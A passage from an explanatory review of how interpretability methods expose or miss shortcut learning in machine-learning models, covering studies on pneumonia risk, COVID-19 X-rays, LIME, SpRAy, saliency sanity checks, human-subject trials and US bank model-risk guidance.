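In the best-known case, from the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A neural network performed best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

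The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers could delete the rule from the rule-based program, but they could not read the neural network to see what else it had learned, so they decided not to use it on patients.

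In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

The model turns the score into a probability of death as logistic regression does. In logistic regression every curve is a straight line, but here the computer learns each curve's shape from the data. For example, risk might stay flat until age 65 and then climb steeply. The researchers' version also includes terms for some pairs of features, which a person can read from a coloured grid.

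In this invented example, the model scores a 75-year-old with asthma:

| Term | Patient's value | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value β₀ | | −4.0 |
| Age | 75 | +0.8 |
| Breathing rate | 32 per minute | +0.4 |
| Asthma | Yes | −0.5 |
| Total | | −3.3 |

The predicted risk is 3.6%, but without the asthma term it would be 5.7%. If the hospital sent home everyone below 4%, this patient would go home because of the asthma.

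On data from 14,199 patients, the additive model again learned that asthma lowers risk, and that a history of chest pain does too. A doctor can see at once that the asthma term has the wrong sign for this use. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, so on this data the researchers did not have to give up accuracy for a readable model.

An ordinary test would not have revealed the fault. The patients in the test set had received the same treatment as those in the training set, so the asthma term improved the test score. The evidence of the fault came from doctors who knew how hospitals treated asthma patients. In the first section's terms, the model would have passed verification against a required AUC but failed validation.

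The repair is simple in an additive model, because a doctor can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it without changing the other terms. Deleting the asthma column and retraining is less reliable, because related features, such as inhaler use, may then reproduce its effect.

### Choosing which predictions to explain

A large neural network has no curves to read, so people have to judge it from explanations of single predictions, and they have time for only a few. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added to LIME a method for choosing which explanations to show. It explains every available case and gives each feature an importance that grows with its weight across all the explanations. It first picks the case whose features have the greatest total importance, then keeps adding the case that contributes the most importance not yet covered.

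Researchers tried LIME on a model that sorts messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". The model was right on 94% of the test set, but LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

To test the suspicion, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject from outside the discussion groups. They compared the original model with one trained on messages from which they had removed many of the suspicious features:

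| Model | Original test set | New web pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A team that relied on the test set would have released the worse model. People recruited online, who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts, were good at picking the better model from explanations of six messages.

Other people repaired the original model. Ten people each read ten explanations and marked the words that the model should ignore, and the computer retrained a model for each person. Five new people then did the same for each new model, and after one more round there were 250 models. On average, accuracy on the web pages rose, although none of the participants had seen those pages. The three rounds took about 11 minutes per model. Accuracy improved more when the selection program chose the messages than when the researchers chose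 them at random.

### Do explanations make people more suspicious?

Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the model labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The model had misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they would trust the model in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

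| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without them, so some of the students might have noticed the snow simply by looking again. Snow is also easy to recognise in a highlighted patch, and the model used almost nothing else. The next section covers later experiments in which explanations failed to reveal a fault.

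### Sorting heatmaps by computer

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that sorts heatmaps into groups, so that people don't have to study thousands of them one by one. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

The researchers compared a neural network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that other researchers had used for years to test image models. The models were almost equally good at finding horses, with scores of 81.6 and 80.5 out of 100. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. For some photographs, the older model's heatmaps highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such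 a tag, in both the training and test data, and no one seems to have noticed.

The researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture. The older model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's classification stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older model classified the picture as a horse.

They had found the tag by looking at heatmaps themselves. Their sorting method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), was meant to make such discoveries easier:

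1. The program computes a heatmap for every image of a class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. It shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, such as 20 by 20 cells.
3. It links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
4. It uses the links to divide the heatmaps into groups.
5. A person looks at examples from each group and decides whether the model has a good reason for its answers.

To estimate the number of groups, the program records the links in a table W, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for all others. In the simplest version, it then calculates L = D − W, where D is a table with each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of L, a set of numbers that summarise its structure, include one zero for each completely separate group. For example, four heatmaps that form two linked pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins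 the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. The large jump after the second value still suggests two groups.

SpRAy found four groups in the older model's horse heatmaps. The model relied on the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and tags in the last two, one of upright photographs and the other of wide ones. This showed that the method could recover a known shortcut.

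SpRAy also found a new shortcut, this one in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so the developers had filled the empty space around other images by repeating the pixels at their edges. Around aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain blue border, which the network had learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the filling method strongly affected its answers. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut.

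### Testing a suspicion against a control

Editing any part of an image may change a prediction slightly. To show that a particular part matters, a team should compare the effect of editing it with the effect of editing other parts. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, made this comparison for models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

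They trained their own models in the same way as several published ones. The healthy and other non-COVID cases came from 112,120 X-rays taken at the NIH Clinical Center, while the 408 COVID-19 images came from scientific articles and websites. A model could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to separate positive from negative cases perfectly.

The models did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers ruled out some other reasons for the drop. Simpler models did no better, and the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

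Heatmaps suggested that the models sometimes used the lungs, but often also the letters that mark left and right, arrows from published figures, and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed the letters and altered the borders. The COVID-19 models usually classified the altered images the opposite way, so the alterations included most of what the models relied on.

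The researchers tested the letters by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The letters from the positive image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and those from the negative image lowered the odds. As a control, they swapped randomly chosen patches of the same size, which had significantly less effect. In another test, they moved the collarbone area to the top of the image, which also raised the predicted odds. Patients' positions differed between the sources, so the models had probably learned position as a shortcut.

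DeGrave and colleagues warn that even the external score may be too high. The difference in patients' positions was also present in the Spanish data, so a model could use it there too. If COVID-19 was more common in one sex at both places, a model could also work out a patient's sex from the X-ray and use that. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease, though they inferred this without measuring how much each shortcut contributed. This conclusion explains why they want developers to use explanations as well as external tests.

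### Which repairs work?

Once a team has confirmed a shortcut, it can collect better data, but this may be slow or impossible. In their 2026 study, Delzer and Bender compared five ways of repairing an image model with the data at hand. Two do not use explanation methods:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of the network, on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group.
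- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups on which it does badly.

The other three do:

- P-ClArC finds the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to the shortcut and replaces it, in every image, with the average for images without the shortcut.
- RR-ClArC finds the same pattern, then retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds counterfactual images to the training data. In one task, most smiling faces had a bold watermark. To turn "not smiling" into "smiling", the program might make the watermark bolder. An expert can see that the mouth has not changed, so the program adds the new image with the label "not smiling" and retrains the model.

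The groups are the four combinations of right answer and shortcut, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark. All the methods except CFKD need a group label for each image.

The researchers deliberately made the task hard. Eight of their nine datasets had only 800 training images and 200 tuning images, and the rarest groups had eight images for training and two for tuning. In one artificial dataset, the model had to judge the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background also indicated the correct answer in 98% of the images. Before any repair, the model was right on 97.5% of the tuning images but on 51.1% of the images in a test set with groups of equal size.

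Each score is the average accuracy over the four groups. The first column of figures is the mean over all nine datasets, calculated from the published results. The other two columns are for medical datasets, one of ovarian follicles, where size is a shortcut for maturity, and one of possible breast-cancer tissue, where colour reveals the hospital.

| Method | Mean of nine datasets | Follicles | Cancer tissue (one of two versions) |
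| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 64.7% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 82.7% | 81.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 79.2% | 81.0% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 76.6% | 81.5% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.8% | 75.1% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 83.9% | 75.4% |

A method based on explanations came first on eight of the nine datasets. On average, CFKD improved accuracy by about 19 percentage points, compared with less than 7 for Group DRO. But much of this advantage came from the artificial squares and the photographs of faces. On the follicles, CFKD beat the much simpler DFR by only 1.2 points, with a test set of about 150 images. On this version of the cancer data, CFKD did not help, and the researchers could not work out why.

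There are other reasons for caution. Both researchers had published work on CFKD. The "expert" in their experiments was a second model they had trained on balanced data, so it already had the knowledge the first model lacked. A real expert would have to judge thousands of generated images. DFR was at a disadvantage because it works best with images the model has not seen in training, and none could be set aside here.

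### Why automatic sorting struggled

In practice, usually nobody has recorded which images contain the shortcut, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with groups found by SpRAy. They got usable groups for only five of the nine datasets.

SpRAy worked almost perfectly on the squares, where the shortcut was the brightness of the whole background. It did much worse on the watermarks, even though Lapuschkin and colleagues had used it to find a copyright tag. That tag was either present or absent, and appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs. The watermarks appeared on every face and varied gradually from faint to bold, and a rare group contained only ten images. Of 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one rare group, only six belonged there. SpRAy found no usable groups in another task, where the shortcut for blond hair was the person's gender, which shows in many small features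 of a face.

Sometimes the program found a pattern other than the shortcut the researchers wanted to remove. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar across the picture instead of by colour, and some faces by the background. These patterns may also have been real shortcuts that arose by chance in such small datasets.

The sorting also took a lot of manual work. Standard grouping programs almost never gave usable results, so the researchers plotted the heatmaps as points and drew the boundaries by hand. They also had to try different layers of the network and many other settings. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and a team without that knowledge might have stopped at the wrong grouping.

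Poor grouping can make a repair harmful. On the follicle data, the repair method RR-ClArC raised accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% when it used the true groups, but lowered it to 68.8% when it used the groups SpRAy found.

### Does the model use the pattern?

A team can also start from the data and look for patterns that a model might exploit. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models, called detectives, that each test for one kind of shortcut in chest X-rays, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate COVID-19 images from the others better than chance, the data contain that shortcut. The tests found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Such tests help a team choose its training data, but they do not show whether a particular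 model uses the shortcut.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, separate these two questions for models that classify text. One of their tasks is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" often goes with contradictions. Their program tests such patterns in four stages:

1. A language model reads examples without labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
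2. The program keeps the patterns that are linked to a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. It looks at texts in which the pattern points to the wrong answer, and checks whether the model gives that answer unusually often.
4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and the program measures how far the prediction moves.

Ten patterns passed the second stage. By the end of the fourth stage, the researchers had confirmed nine of them in BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, and six in its successor, RoBERTa. One pattern multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten in the data, but neither model relied on it, so a team that looked only at the data would have tried to fix a fault the models didn't have.

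In film reviews, the program found strong patterns but no shortcuts. Words such as "awful" go with negative reviews because they express the opinion the model is supposed to detect. Rewriting a review without changing its meaning therefore barely changed the prediction.

The researchers then used the confirmed patterns to repair the models. BERT tended to label one sentence as following from another if the two shared most of their words, which is wrong for pairs like "The judge thanked the witness" and "The witness thanked the judge". On a test of such pairs, the best repair raised BERT's accuracy from about 52% to 65%, while lowering its accuracy on ordinary pairs by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa, which started at 74% on the same test, gained about four points.

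The second task was to recognise abusive comments. The comments were grouped by the people they mentioned and whether they were abusive, and BERT's accuracy on its worst group rose from 59% to 72%. An earlier study had reached 70% using groups that people had labelled by hand. DFR, the method that worked best here, had not helped with the sentence pairs.

Another repair shows why a team has to retest each kind of error. Compared with the same repair based on simple word counts, it made BERT better at accepting harmless comments about all eight groups of people in the data, such as religious or ethnic groups, but worse at catching abuse aimed at each group.

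UNMASK can find only patterns that fit into a short piece of code, so it would miss a shortcut based on topic or writing style. Its rewriting step also doesn't always preserve a text's right answer, though it did in 94 of 100 rewritten texts checked. Because the program often removes several patterns from a text at once, it can overstate the effect of any single one.

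## When do explanations mislead the people who check a model?

An explanation can misrepresent the model, for example by highlighting the lungs in an X-ray when the model relied on a label in the corner. An accurate explanation can also fail to help if the person reading it overlooks the fault it shows or finds an excuse for it. More accurate methods would not prevent those mistakes, so researchers have tested both the methods and the people who use them.

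### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

A network's weights hold everything it learned in training. Replacing them with random numbers makes the predictions worthless, and a heatmap that describes the network should change too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by randomising the weights of image networks layer by layer, starting at the output, and comparing the new heatmaps with the originals.

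Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed. Guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. This method is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network. Its heatmaps look strikingly similar to the pictures produced by an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

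With integrated gradients, the signs of the contributions became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but the picture still looked like the object. This is partly because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from a black baseline. For example, if four pixels have brightness 0, 1, 1 and 0, and random gradients of 0.3, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, their contributions are 0, −0.5, 0.2 and 0. The two bright pixels stand out even with random gradients, so a viewer who ignores the signs sees the shape of the object and may assume that the network recognised it.

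In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Some of their heatmaps still looked plausible.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. In its experiments on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its heatmaps looked different from those for a random network. A failed test is therefore a warning about a method on one kind of image, so a team should run the test on its own images.

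### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A heatmap can depend on the model and still not expose a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts to find out when explanations reveal them. In hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, they added a hospital tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty. They also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

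They called a model faulty only if adding the shortcut to other images switched its answer to the linked class more than 85% of the time. For a clean model, the figure had to be below 10%. They then compared heatmaps on a scale where 1 means identical, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity and scores above 0.75 mean high similarity. These are the results for integrated gradients with the hospital tag:

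| Comparison | Similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Faulty model's heatmap of a tagged X-ray, and a map of the tag alone | 0.67 |
| Clean model's heatmap of a tagged X-ray, and a map of the tag alone | 0.46 |
| Faulty and clean models' heatmaps of untagged X-rays | 0.35 |

The method highlighted the tag when the X-ray contained one, but it also partly highlighted the tag for a model that did not use it, and a team could waste time on that false alarm. On X-rays without a tag, the heatmaps could not highlight one, though they still differed between the two models. A real team could not make that comparison because it has no clean copy of its model, and the difference would not show that a tag was the cause. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

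The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for release. A rating of 1 meant "definitely not" and 5 meant "definitely". Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. Apart from a group with no explanations, they saw one of three kinds: SmoothGrad, which averages gradient heatmaps over noisy copies of the image; TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that people have defined; or a list of the training images that most influenced the prediction. These were the median ratings:

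| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV leaned towards rejecting the faulty model. Among people without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the model's ratings only to the neutral midpoint. In the husky experiment, by contrast, most students identified the snow as the model's shortcut after they saw explanations, but it was unusually easy to spot.

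Researchers still disagree about whether explanations can reveal unsuspected shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may be able to, and proposes a common scale for comparing different types of method on this task.

Explanations can also mislead when a developer wants to hide a fault. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can build a model that discriminates by race while LIME and SHAP both produce harmless-looking explanations. A bank or regulator should therefore not treat explanations alone as proof that a supplier's model is fair, but should also compare the model's decisions across groups of real applicants.

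### When methods disagree

A team might run several explanation methods, hoping to catch a wrong explanation. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

The researchers measured disagreement in several ways. Suppose LIME's top three reasons for a refusal are debt, late payments and postcode, in that order, and SHAP's are debt, postcode and late payments. The feature agreement is 3/3, because the lists contain the same features, but the rank agreement is 1/3, because only debt has the same position in both. If the two explanations differ only on whether the postcode raised or lowered the risk, the sign agreement is 2/3.

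"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For images, the result depended on the size of the features. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored patches of the image, ranked them almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

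In another part of the study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Relying on intuition is risky when looking for faults, because a shortcut is usually something the checker did not expect. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

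Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong, because methods such as LIME and SHAP measure different things. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, which would spare users some confusion. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so a team would still have to test their explanations.

### Why a contribution of zero can be misleading

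SHAP and integrated gradients have mathematical guarantees that many other methods lack. Both are complete, meaning the contributions they assign to features add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Both are also linear, so if a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, a feature's contribution depends only on its own effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that these properties do not let a user work out how the model would respond to a change in a feature.

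In an invented example, four models predict default from debt alone. The applicant's debts equal 50% of income, and the baseline is two past borrowers with debts of 20% and 80% of income. Because debt is the only feature, its contribution must equal the applicant's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk of those two borrowers.

| Model | Risk at 20% debt | At 45% | At 50% | At 55% | At 80% | Contribution of debt |
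| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8% | 18% | 20% | 22% | 32% | 0 |
| B | 32% | 22% | 20% | 18% | 8% | 0 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| D | 4% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 16% | +10 points |

More debt raises the applicant's risk in model A, lowers it in B and makes no difference in C, yet debt's contribution is zero in all three. In D, a small change in debt would have no effect, but debt's contribution is 10 points. The contribution depends on how the model treats people who are very different from this applicant, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if the applicant's debts changed.

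The theorem generalises this to any two ways in which a model might respond to small changes in a feature. If the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, one model can respond in the first way and another in the second, while the feature has the same contribution in both. Someone who sees only the contribution cannot tell the two models apart. In the worst case, the sensitivity and specificity of any rule they use add up to no more than 100%, which is what tossing a coin achieves.

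Explanations might be more reliable on real networks than in the worst case, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the explanations to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, but the experiments tested single pixels, and people who check a model would more often ask about a whole region.

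Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of change in the feature. If a checker tries n random values within a distance δ of the original, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε is:

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each try has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, and five tries have a 92% chance. The test raises no false alarms, but the number of runs it needs grows very quickly when several features may act together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs give a more than 90% chance of revealing the effect. A team that already suspects the watermark can erase it instead.

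### When people misread a sound explanation

A faithful explanation helps only if someone notices what is odd about it. In the 2020 study *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received census records, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and plots from either SHAP or a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature.

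The researchers built six common problems into the task. In one, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, to imitate careless handling of missing values, and the predictions jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. One participant saw it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person noticed that three job categories were the same one under different names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

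The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw plots with rearranged labels, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct plots, but their confidence in the explanations was not significantly lower, and they considered the model about as ready for release. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model favourably for release. Some said they trusted their experience or the performance figures, and others were reassured simply because there were plots.

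Showing people more of how a model works can even make its errors harder to catch. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, but some also saw the model's weights.

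The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights had the information to spot this mistake, but they corrected it less than people who could not see them. The result held in a second experiment with lower prices. Seeing the weights did help people predict the model's output when it used only two features, but it did not lead them to follow the model's good predictions more closely.

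The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the flat itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see its weights corrected its error better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out unusual flats, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. The participants were not experts, and they judged single predictions rather than whether to release a model. But a doctor or loan officer who sees too much detail could also fail to correct a model's error.

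### Explanations in medical decisions

Professionals can also miss a model's bias. In a randomised trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, 457 American clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Without a model, they were right 73.0% of the time. The researchers then showed them predictions from either an ordinary model or one with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in very old patients. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

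| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11 points. Adding heatmaps reduced that loss by only about two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clinicians worked on written cases, so the trial does not show how often a biased model would harm patients on a ward.

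People can also credit explanations for improvements that came from the predictions. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants used a model's advice to decide whether patients had a throat infection. They caught between 60% and 62% of the infections on average, compared with 10% when they used a standard clinical rule. Along with the advice, one group saw which features contributed to it, another saw similar examples, and a third saw only information about the model's performance. All three groups did about equally well, so the improvement over the clinical rule is not evidence that explanations helped.

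### Should high-stakes decisions use only interpretable models?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. A post hoc explanation that matched the model on every input could replace the model. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and the user usually cannot tell when. Suppose a simple explanatory model agrees with a bank's opaque model on 90% of applicants. For the other 10%, it gives reasons for a decision that the bank's model did not make. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can read the calculation that produces the prediction.

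Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate than more complex ones, at least on tables of meaningful features. Some results support this. In the pneumonia project, the additive model slightly outperformed a random forest. In the census task that Kaur and colleagues used, the additive model was right on 90.7% of the test cases and the more complex model on 90.4%. Participants in that study also read the additive model's plots more accurately than SHAP's, and with less mental effort.

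Other researchers reply that opaque models are often more accurate, and Krishna and colleagues note this of deep neural networks. This matters most for images and sound, where a single pixel or sample means nothing to a person. Some image models are partly readable because they compare parts of an image with stored examples, but a doctor still has to work out what makes the parts similar. Refusing to use an opaque model that finds more tumours also harms patients.

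In the experiments with flats, the model was a simple weighted sum, the kind Rudin recommends, yet seeing its weights made participants worse at catching a serious error. People who can see how a model works may still look in the wrong place. This result weakens the case for showing the formula to every user more than the case for using interpretable models, because a team that checks a model before release has more time and knows what to look for.

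For loan records and similar tables, these findings are a reason to try an interpretable model first, and to use an opaque one only if it does clearly better on an external test. For scans and camera images, there may be no interpretable model with similar accuracy, so developers have to rely more on testing.

### Can a faithful explanation expose a proxy?

Even a perfect explanation method would have a limit. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) consider a model that relies on a proxy, a feature that correlates with the disease in every population anyone can test. Their example is the patient's position in the X-rays from the COVID-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues.

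If every ill patient lies down for the X-ray and every healthy one stands, a model that uses the patient's position can make the same predictions as one that uses the lungs. The two models would then get the same test scores on all the available patients. Collecting more patients helps only if some of the ill ones stand or some of the healthy ones lie down.

An explanation may distinguish the two models, depending on how the method treats unknown features. Suppose half the patients are ill, and both models predict a risk of 100% for an ill patient, 50 percentage points above the average. If SHAP fills in unknown features from similar patients, it can infer the state of the lungs from the position and vice versa. Each feature then gets 25 points in both models, so the explanations are identical. If SHAP treats the features as independent, it assigns all 50 points to the lungs in one model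 and to the position in the other. This requires running the models on combinations that never occur in the data, such as healthy lungs in a patient who is lying down.

A faithful explanation can sometimes show that a model relies on a patient's position, but it cannot show that this is a mistake, because that is a fact about medicine, not the model. Oh and Jin are right about this, but they mainly criticise scientists who treat a model's explanation as a discovery about nature. A hospital checking a model has an easier task because its doctors already know that lying down is not a sign of infection. Doctors supplied the same kind of knowledge when they recognised that asthma does not protect pneumonia patients.

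The problem is harder when experts have no such knowledge. If a model relies on an unfamiliar texture in an eye scan, the texture may be an early sign of disease or a trace left by the camera. More explanations of the same model will not show which it is. The team needs an ill patient without the texture, or a healthy one with it. To get such a case in the X-ray example, Oh and Jin describe editing an image so that the disease changes but the position does not, or finding a ward that X-rays every patient in the same position. Developers could also build a model that cannot use position, but they would first have to know that position was irrelevant.

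A proxy may do no harm while the pattern lasts. But if the hospital changes its X-ray procedure, the second model will start to fail, and the people checking it could not have foreseen this from its earlier good scores.

### Precautions

Before a team relies on an explanation method, it can test the method on models with known faults. For example, it can plant a shortcut in a copy of its training data, train one model on that copy and another on clean data, and see whether the explanations help it tell the two models apart. Checking how the explanations change when a model's weights are randomised takes less work. Both checks should use the team's own kind of data, since results on other images may not carry over.

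The team should also choose the explanation method and its settings before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the explanation that looks most reasonable. If two methods disagree about an important feature, the team can change that feature and rerun the model. The same test is worth doing when a method gives an important feature a contribution near zero.

Reviewers need testing too. A manager can mix a deliberately faulty model or a scrambled explanation in with the real ones and count how many reviewers object. If most approve it, their approval of the real model is weak evidence. Reviewers may do better if they write down their own judgment of a case before seeing the model's answer, and if the software points out unusual cases, as it did for the flats.

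## How are lending models checked in banks?

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise how US banks use models. Their joint *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* of 17 April 2026, which bankers call SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011. Banks do not have to follow the new guidance, but they must obey the laws against discrimination in lending and tell refused applicants why they were refused.

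The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical and machine-learning models, but not spreadsheet arithmetic, fixed rules, or generative and agentic AI. How much checking a model needs depends on its complexity, its purpose and how much of the bank's business relies on it. A model that decides every credit-card application needs more scrutiny than one that chooses who receives a leaflet.

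### Design and testing

Suppose a bank is developing a model to approve personal loans. The developers first write down its purpose, because a model that ranks applicants well may still be bad at estimating the bank's losses. Reviewers then examine the choice of data, features and assumptions. They can compare each weight in a logistic regression with what lenders know about borrowers, but a model that combines a thousand decision trees has no short list of weights to read. The agencies suggest that for some models, "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. They don't define these measures or require a particular one, so a bank could use permutation importance, SHAP values or another method.

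The agencies also mention out-of-sample tests, on borrowers left out of the training data, and out-of-time tests. In this invented out-of-time test, the bank trained its model on loans from 2019 to 2022 and scored 10,000 loans from 2023:

| Predicted risk | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5% | 6,000 | 120 | 130 |
| 5% to 15% | 3,000 | 270 | 350 |
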